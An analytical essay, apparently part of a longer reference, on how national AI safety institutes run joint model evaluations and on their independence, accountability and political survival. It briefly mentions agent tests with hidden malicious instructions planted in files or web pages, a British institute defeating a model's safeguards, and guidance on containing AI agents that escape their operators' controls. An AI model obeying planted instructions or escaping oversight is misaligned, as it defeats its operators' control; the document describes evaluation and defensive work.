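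Secrecy is another obstacle. Metrologists can send a weight between laboratories, but a developer may refuse to show a second institute an unreleased model, and a government may keep its test questions classified. The American and Chinese metrology institutes both take part in the 1999 arrangement despite their governments' rivalry. In AI, the nearest equivalent to a weight that institutes from both countries could examine is an open-weight model.

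## What joint tests show about who designs and who runs evaluations

In a joint testing exercise, several members of the Network evaluate the same AI models together. The Network has published three: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The members mainly wanted to improve their methods, so the models' scores matter less than how the institutes divided the work. The reports describe this division in enough detail to compare government offices, host institutes and consortia.

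### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot and tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that specialists from the three institutes met weekly and used three public benchmarks, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages.

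On the mathematics problems, Singapore first reported a score of 89.9%, while the American institute reported 96.4%. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software picked out the final number differently. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The reading scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, on a scale of 0 to 100. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions. This was a legitimate choice, and no team had made a mistake.

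Three expert teams could therefore test the same model on the same questions and get scores that differ by more than nine points. One remedy is to have a single institute run everything, as the Network mostly did in its later work on languages, but that institute then controls much of the evaluation.

### The multilingual and cybersecurity exercise of February 2025

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The exercise had one strand on languages and another on cybersecurity.

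*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the language strand. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to defeat the models' safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgements.

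Singapore also wrote the guide for these human annotators and built the calculator that produced the scores. The other institutes translated or checked prompts, labelled answers and analysed the results in their languages. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

The annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. The judge disagreed with people in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, with the highest rate, 18.9%, in Japanese. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

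Local knowledge also exposed faults in the questions. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

### The July 2025 exercise on AI agents

The third exercise was the largest and had two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

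Singapore tested two models as agents in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The larger, closed model is labelled Model A in the report, and the smaller, open-weight one Model B. Two other models served as judges. Each language had 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and Kenya contributed ten new ones on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

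Each agent had tools that simulated actions such as reading a file or sending money. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. The remaining tasks were innocent but vague or risky, such as sending information to a person who shared a name with someone else. The judges and human annotators then examined the agent's reasoning, every tool it had used, and its final answer.

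Model A passed 46% of tasks on average and Model B 23%. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly, so these figures don't measure safety alone. The Canadian team found that Model B did better in Farsi than in English on tests for leaks of sensitive information, but suspected this was only because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. If so, the model would become less safe as its Farsi improved. The French team concluded that evaluators should report a separate pass rate for each kind of task.

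The judges were less reliable than in February, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

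In the cybersecurity strand, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents worked around the missing tool. Doubling the limit on the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random worsened one model's results but hardly affected the other's, so evaluators should try several settings on a few tasks before a full test.

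The testers also found faults in the tasks. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of these attempts might have failed anyway, but a tester who never read the records of the attempts could easily underestimate what a model can do.

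No fourth exercise was publicly known by late 2026. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting in July mentions no new joint test.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used these exercises to study who controls an evaluation. They distinguish design authority, which is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how it is scored, from infrastructure authority, which is control of the computing power, data, money and model access the evaluation needs.

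Design authority has two levels. An institute has framework authority if it sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer, and content authority if it contributes tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules. Kenya had content authority in July 2025 because it wrote tasks that annotators and judges scored under Singapore's framework.

Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and each Network member's role in the joint exercises. There are 29 records of these roles, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, in which the United States did not take part. The two kinds of authority combine in four ways.

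| Configuration | Who holds design authority? | Who holds infrastructure authority? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or both sides in part | Others | Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks that Singapore ran |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody if the project ran no models | African researchers designed AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 languages, but relied on credits from Google and OpenAI |
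| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda designed a speech-recognition study and ran it on processors paid for by a grant |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed |

"Extractive" is harsher than the evidence requires in Kenya's case. Kenyan staff co-authored the reports on the second and third exercises and may have been content with their share of the work. Canada would fall into the same category, since it translated and analysed but has no recorded model runs. The category is more useful for describing what an institute controls than for judging how its partners treated it.

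Records of joint tests also provide little evidence of a body's authority outside those tests. The AI Office had a small part in designing one joint test, but it belongs to the Commission, which has the legal power to demand access to models.

### Who led the exercises and who ran the models

Adan and colleagues' main finding about the Network is that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Their appendix lists eight cases in which an institute led an exercise or one of its strands, and the institute ran models in all eight. Institutes ran models in only five of the 14 other cases with a recorded role.

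Kenya's role grew between the joint exercises of February and July 2025, but its institute has no documented model runs in either. In February it labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in July it also designed tasks and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. France, South Korea and Australia also contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise, but all three ran their own tests.

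An institute that cannot run a test cannot easily repeat it on the next model or check the leader's results. In the 12 African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design were never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

The same division could appear inside a consortium. If Indian linguists wrote questions for a central team in Delhi, they would control the content but depend on that team to run any later tests.

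Adan and colleagues want each participant to lead testing for at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring, and to receive model access and computing power directly. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. The pilot's results suggest that findings would be harder to compare if several institutes used their own scoring methods. The Network could avoid much of this problem by keeping common rules and letting more members rerun the tests, as Japan and Australia did in February 2025. Developers' permission was not an obstacle to such reruns in the language strand, because both models were open-weight.

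They are less convincing when they note that the automated judges in July were least reliable in the languages of participants with the least control over the infrastructure, because the February results do not fit this pattern. In February, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders, while Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. The amount of training text in each language, or the difficulty of particular tasks, could explain as much of the variation as the distribution of authority.

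### Sorting the members by institutional form

Adan and colleagues did not record whether each member was a government office, a consortium or something else. The sorting below is this reference's own, and combines the counts in their appendix with each body's form in late 2026.

| Member | Form | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
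| United Kingdom | Government office | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | Government office with an attached consortium | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | Government office | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | Government office | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| European Union | Government office that is also a regulator | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Singapore | Designated host | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | Designated host with an attached consortium | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
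| France | Consortium | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | Consortium around a small government office | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | None of the four | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Government offices ran models in 8 of their 11 recorded roles, host institutes in 4 of 5, and consortia in 1 of 4. No consortium has led any of the joint testing. A body's role seems at first to be linked to its form, with consortia in the weaker position.

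Singapore is the clearest evidence that an institute can lead joint tests without being a government office. Its institute is a university centre, yet it is the only member besides the UK to have led in all three exercises. In the last two, it supplied the testing platform and annotation guides for a whole strand. Its partner is a state agency, IMDA, and the records don't show how much of the work each did. So Singapore's example shows that a national institute's staff can work at a university, but not that a university could lead without the state's help.

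The two consortia also made different contributions. France contributed its own cybersecurity benchmark in February 2025. In July it wrote new tasks and tools, translated and labelled data, and tested an additional model on its own computers. Canada did skilled work on Cantonese and Farsi but has no documented model runs. The records list each country as one participant, so they don't show how INESIA's members divided the French work.

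Australia is hard to classify. Its government announced an institute only in November 2025, after all three exercises. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists technical experts for the third exercise from the national science agency's Data61 unit, the University of New South Wales and three other organisations. At the time, Australia worked much like a consortium coordinated by a ministry. If it counts as one, consortia ran models in 3 of 6 roles instead of 1 of 4, and the gap between them and the government offices shrinks considerably.

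Even without this problem, ten members are too few for a firm conclusion. Only four have led, and a random choice of four from the ten would leave out both France and Canada one time in three.

The age of the institutes explains the pattern at least as well. Four of the five oldest bodies have led joint testing, and none of the younger ones has. Canada's institute opened in the month of the pilot, and France announced INESIA only days before the results of the second exercise appeared. Neither institute, however it was organized, had much time to build a testing platform.

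Wealth and staffing may also explain the division. All four leaders come from rich countries, and the British institute has a large technical staff. Kenya is the poorest member and has run no models. But Canada is rich and has run none either, so wealth alone does not explain the division. Canada may have chosen to specialise in languages, and Kenya may have made a similar choice. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the participants, which could settle this.

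Published documents also leave out some of the work. Reports usually describe the leaders' contributions most fully, and the pilot's report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records contain no known role. Sources also disagree about who led the July exercise. The Australian department names Japan, Singapore and the UK, while Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK. If the department is right, Japan would be an exception to the main finding, because it led the exercise but has no documented model runs in it.

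A government office may also get much of its design work from outside. The American office, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, partners with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes their first joint product, a set of 600 chemistry questions on which Scale has already tested about 30 models. Outsiders therefore can't infer who wrote an office's tests, or even who ran them, from the fact that it is part of the government.

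## Independence, accountability and survival under political change

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, the American office's partner on the chemistry questions. Meta develops advanced models that the office may test, and the purchase came four months after Scale and the office announced their partnership. Nothing public suggests that Meta influenced the questions, and the results were unfavourable to developers. FedScoop reports that models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Even so, a government that wants an independent test now has to check who owns the company that writes it.

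Consortia have similar ties among their own members. They also have to decide who is responsible for a mistake and outlast the politicians who founded them.

### Members that build models or compete for money

Two members of CnAISDA both develop and evaluate models. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released Wu Dao 2.0, then one of the largest models in the world. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the InternLM family of language models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that ranks models from many developers. Singer and colleagues count both among the members with substantial work on safety evaluations, but say the quality and nature of the members' evaluations are sometimes unclear.

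A laboratory in this position can favour its own models without altering a score, by choosing subjects they handle well or spending longer finding the instructions that work best for them. Outsiders could look for such bias if the laboratory published its questions and settings, but other developers could then train on the questions. No public evidence shows that either institution has biased a result. CAICT, another member, has a different conflict of interest, because it tests companies' models and helps lead their trade group.

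Inria, a member of France's INESIA, has less at stake in any particular model. Its researchers developed CamemBERT, a French language model, with Facebook's AI laboratory in 2019, but Inria does not sell a chatbot. Its main conflict of interest is over funding, because it manages the €13.5 million national programme on AI evaluation and its own teams work in the same field. If they apply, Inria will be both funder and applicant, and it is unclear how the programme will separate the two roles. Canada has a comparable problem, since two institutes that receive grants also supply the co-directors of the council that advises on those grants.

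Competition for grants can also weaken members' checks on each other. Two laboratories that expect to compete next year have a reason to keep their best tests to themselves. If each expects to review the other's work, both may be lenient.

Defenders of consortia can reply that the people who build models know best how those models fail, and that a member can recuse itself when the group tests its product. Recusal works for CnAISDA, which has several other members with technical staff. It is harder for INESIA, where each of the four members has a different speciality and Inria supplies most of the research. Recusal also doesn't reduce dependence on grants, which every research member needs.

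### Government offices and the companies they test

Araujo and colleagues describe worries that government officials who need a company's permission to test its models may become reluctant to criticise it, and that visible cooperation may persuade politicians that binding rules are unnecessary. They suggest that institutes publish their work and leave regulation to other agencies. But they also see a case for combining the institutes' work with regulation, since a regulator with its own technical experts could write better rules.

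The evidence on how close these bodies are to AI companies is mixed. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that OpenAI and other companies urged the US administration to preserve the powers of the American office, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The companies may have defended the office because they did not fear its testing, or they may just have preferred a civilian office to an intelligence agency. In Britain, the AI Security Institute disclosed that it had defeated the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, despite its dependence on the company.

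An institute's dependence on developers is harder to detect when a test never takes place. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses the British institute access before release. The institute could stay silent to protect its relationship with the developer, and outsiders would have no report to criticise.

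Consortia can handle conflicts of interest more easily than offices can, because a member with a conflict can leave that test to the others. An office cannot hand off its own dependence on developers for access, so it needs a legal power like the European Commission's, or some other way to stop developers from choosing who checks them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It claims that safety assessments still rely entirely on developers and the firms they select, which overlooks the British tests. The proposal would also suit university laboratories in a consortium, which need money that does not come from the companies they test.

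A government office can also be too close to politicians. In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival. Hindustan Times reports that some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. A minister could not remove a professor at a Canadian institute so easily, though Chinese universities offer less protection because the Communist Party is involved in running them.

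### Who answers for a missed risk

Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Outsiders must be able to see what a body did, some forum must be able to make it explain itself, and that forum must be able to impose consequences. A consortium can fail the second requirement because it is unclear who should explain.

INESIA's division of work could make it hard to hold anyone accountable for a missed danger. Suppose its members test a model and find nothing alarming, and a terrorist group later uses it to make a biological weapon. ANSSI could truthfully say that it had tested only hacking, LNE that it had checked only whether the results were repeatable, and Inria that nobody had asked it to study biology. The fault would lie with the two supervisors, who divide the work, but each could blame the other, whereas in Britain one minister would have to answer to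 Parliament.

Araujo and colleagues raise the same danger of diffused responsibility about institutes that overlap with older organisations. They also give the usual reply, that overlap provides another line of defence. If each member has a 70% chance of finding a certain flaw, one member testing alone misses it 30% of the time, while two testing independently both miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if each assumes that the other is testing for the flaw, both will miss it. Overlap therefore helps only if the coordinator deliberately assigns the same test to two members. Even then, members who use the same software and questions will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure will be above 9%.

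| Body | Who answers to parliament or the public | Who can block publication | Who must act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The minister responsible for the Cabinet Office | The institute and its department; developers, through access agreements | Nobody |
| US centre | Formally, the commerce secretary | In practice, the White House | Nobody publicly known |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission | The Commission decides, and can order the developer to act |
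| INESIA | The prime minister and the economy minister, through the supervisors | Unclear; probably either supervisor | Nobody publicly known |
| Indian hub | The electronics minister | Unclear; probably the ministry | Nobody publicly known |
| CnAISDA | Nobody publicly known | Unclear; each member controls its own results | Nobody publicly known |

The last column is a weakness of offices as well as consortia, because outside the EU a finding is only advice.

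### What each body has to disclose

British government departments publish audited accounts every year, answer parliamentary questions and reply to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. They can withhold material whose release would harm national security or a company's commercial interests, which probably covers much of what the AI Security Institute learns. The public still finds out the institute's budget, how many staff it has and how many models it has tested.

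American agencies have similar duties, but a government can resist them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office withheld key documents about its voluntary framework for testing models. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued for them under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) explains that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to INESIA and the other foreign institutes.

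France has had a law on access to public documents since 1978, with an exception for defence secrets. INESIA has no legal personality, so a citizen has to work out which member or supervisor holds a document and ask that body. A request to LNE may succeed where one to the SGDSN, the defence and security secretariat, would fail. INESIA's members, supervisors, missions and eleven projects are public, but its budget and staff numbers are not known.

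India's hub is part of the electronics ministry's AI programme, so the Right to Information Act of 2005 should apply to it. Private partners would not normally have to answer information requests, so the public would have to rely on the ministry's records. Ministers also answer questions in parliament, though the minister's reply of December 2024 avoided the two main questions. The hub's design and projects are public, but no list of its partners or payments is known.

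CnAISDA names its members and some of its experts, and its hosts publish accounts of its events. China's rules on open government information apply to administrative agencies, and CnAISDA is not known to be one. A citizen could ask the industry ministry for information about CAICT's work, but there is no obvious agency to ask about CnAISDA.

On paper, an office has stronger legal duties than a consortium. But in late 2026, France had disclosed more about INESIA's plans than the United States had about its testing framework. This comparison slightly favors France, because a list of projects is less sensitive than a method for judging cyber weapons.

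### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute lost its founding director soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

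The new centre kept most of the old one's structure and functions. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) left it in the standards agency NIST, with voluntary agreements with developers and responsibility for unclassified evaluations. Its new name omitted the word "safety", and its scope narrowed. The statement directed it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which left less room for research on dangers not yet demonstrated, such as loss of control. It also gained the political tasks of assessing adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

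Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission" on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and competitiveness, with less concern for public accountability. MacKenzie was right about the centre's daily work during its first year. Carvao's worry about accountability now seems better founded, although the decisive change came from a national security dispute in 2026, not from the new name.

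The US administration also put funding for safety work abroad in doubt when it dismantled most of the US Agency for International Development, which was to supply $3.8 million of the $11 million pledged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A consortium faces the same risk if its grants pass through an agency that the government may cut for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The American office in late 2026

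On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that the tests for cyber capabilities will be classified and that the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. Hickok accepts that secrecy prevents adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the threshold consistently.

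That month officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times. They also made it remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Internal testing continued. The halt seems to have been partial, because the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 dates from July. Officials may have made an exception for foreign models, but their reasons are not public.

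The office then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By November it had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Its budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three of the office's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress findings. Others thought the move could bring the office influence and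 money.

CAISSI still produces some public work. In October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work. The office lost its public assessments of models and much of its control over its own affairs, but kept its internal tests, guidance and partnership with Scale.

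The administration has given part of the oversight to the companies. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the signatories of the voluntary accord of September 2026 promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee will judge whether they have kept the accord. It is unclear what part, if any, CAISSI will play.

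### The British renaming

The British institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, four months before the American institute changed its own. The government also narrowed the British institute's scope, excluding bias, discrimination and wider social harms. Rost notes that this was the second change to the mandate in 15 months. Ministers could make both changes easily because they had created the institute by decision rather than by statute.

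The effects were milder than in the United States. The institute kept its staff and its access agreements and went on publishing tests, including the simulated network attack of 2026. Researchers who worked on bias lost a potential ally in government. In a consortium, a university could have continued work on bias under its own name, although the government might have stopped paying for it.

### Do consortia last longer?

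Supporters of consortia can argue that a consortium survives political change because its members existed before it and do not need it. The American case partly supports this, because the White House removed a director, stopped most public assessments and changed the reporting lines by dealing with a single small office. A French government that lost interest in INESIA would still have ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN, each with its own budget and reasons to test AI. Rost rates the British institute's resilience as "strained", partly because nothing would replace it if it failed. Rost acknowledges that this is one analyst's judgement, but having several institutions clearly protects better against that danger than having one.

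The consortium attached to the American office has also lasted. In October 2026, after both changes to the office's name, a task group of the consortium, now called the NIST SI Consortium, commented on the guidance about escaped agents. However, NIST organises the consortium, so its survival shows that members can outlast a political change when a permanent agency gives them work. It does not show that a free-standing consortium would survive one.

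Opponents can answer that a consortium may lapse without anyone noticing, because nobody has the job of keeping it running. The Chinese AI Safety Network, which Zeng Yi announced in June 2024, may be an example. By October, Araujo and colleagues had found no public news of its activities. They could not tell whether the projects on its website involved the network or were work its members would have done anyway. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, and no known public statement explains what became of the earlier network.

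No legislature asks why when CnAISDA goes for months without known activity, but CAISI's silence drew a response within about two months. Journalists reported it, OpenAI asked for more support for the office, and members of Congress demanded to know why the assessments had stopped. Five senators also asked for an unclassified account of how the administration restricts access to advanced models, and called for a framework in law (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). A House panel had already advanced a bill to give the office a legal basis and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The assessments had still not resumed by November, but the public knew that they had stopped.

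Each argument is right about a different part of a consortium. The members' skills are safer in a consortium, and a later government could bring the members together again faster than it could rebuild a closed office. The joint work is more fragile, and it is the main reason to found a consortium. It includes the agreement on who tests what, the common software and the dealings with developers. INESIA is less exposed than CnAISDA because it has named supervisors and a programme for 2026 and 2027 that outsiders can check. No consortium is yet known to have faced a government that wanted to close it, so the claim that consortia last longer is still a prediction.

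### Safeguards

These cases suggest five safeguards, which some bodies already have in part.

| Safeguard | Government offices | Consortia |
|---|---|---|
| Published charter | EU AI Office, in law; US centre, in the statement of June 2025; UK institute, in policy documents only | INESIA has an announcement and a programme; India has a published design; none known for CnAISDA |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | EU rules for outside experts; general rules for officials in the UK and US | Unclear for INESIA and the Indian hub; none known for CnAISDA |
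| Small permanent staff | All three | Canada's central office; India advertised for a director in 2026; none known for INESIA or CnAISDA |
| Named official who receives findings | None known with a public duty to reply | None known |
| Scheduled review | EU AI Office, by August 2028 | None known |

A charter should state who supervises the consortium, who may speak for it and who can stop a publication. It need not be a statute, although a statute is harder for a minister to change quickly. South Korea's institute has a basis in law, and the American bill would give CAISSI one.

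Conflict-of-interest rules should cover grants as well as products. The EU has a rule on outside experts' contracts with developers. A consortium could apply it to each of its members and publish what they report. It should also bar members from leading tests of their own models or judging their own grant applications.

A permanent staff of three or four could keep the list of tests, renew access agreements and notice when a member stops taking part. Singer and colleagues suggest that Tsinghua's experts could form part of a secretariat if CnAISDA ever created one. This work is mostly routine, so famous professors are a poor choice for it unless they have administrators to help.

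The official who receives findings should be required to answer them. For example, the official could have 30 days to say what the government will do about a serious finding, with a confidential version for classified material. Kratsios and Cairncross will receive reports from CAISSI's senior staff, but no known rule requires them to reply or tell Congress. This is the only safeguard that every body in the table lacks, and it would cost almost nothing.

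The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 how its AI Office is working. Consortia have only the dates when their funding or plans end. INESIA's programme runs to the end of 2027, and Canada's five-year funding ends around 2029. Either date could serve as a review date if the government had to publish what the members had achieved together before renewing or ending the arrangement.
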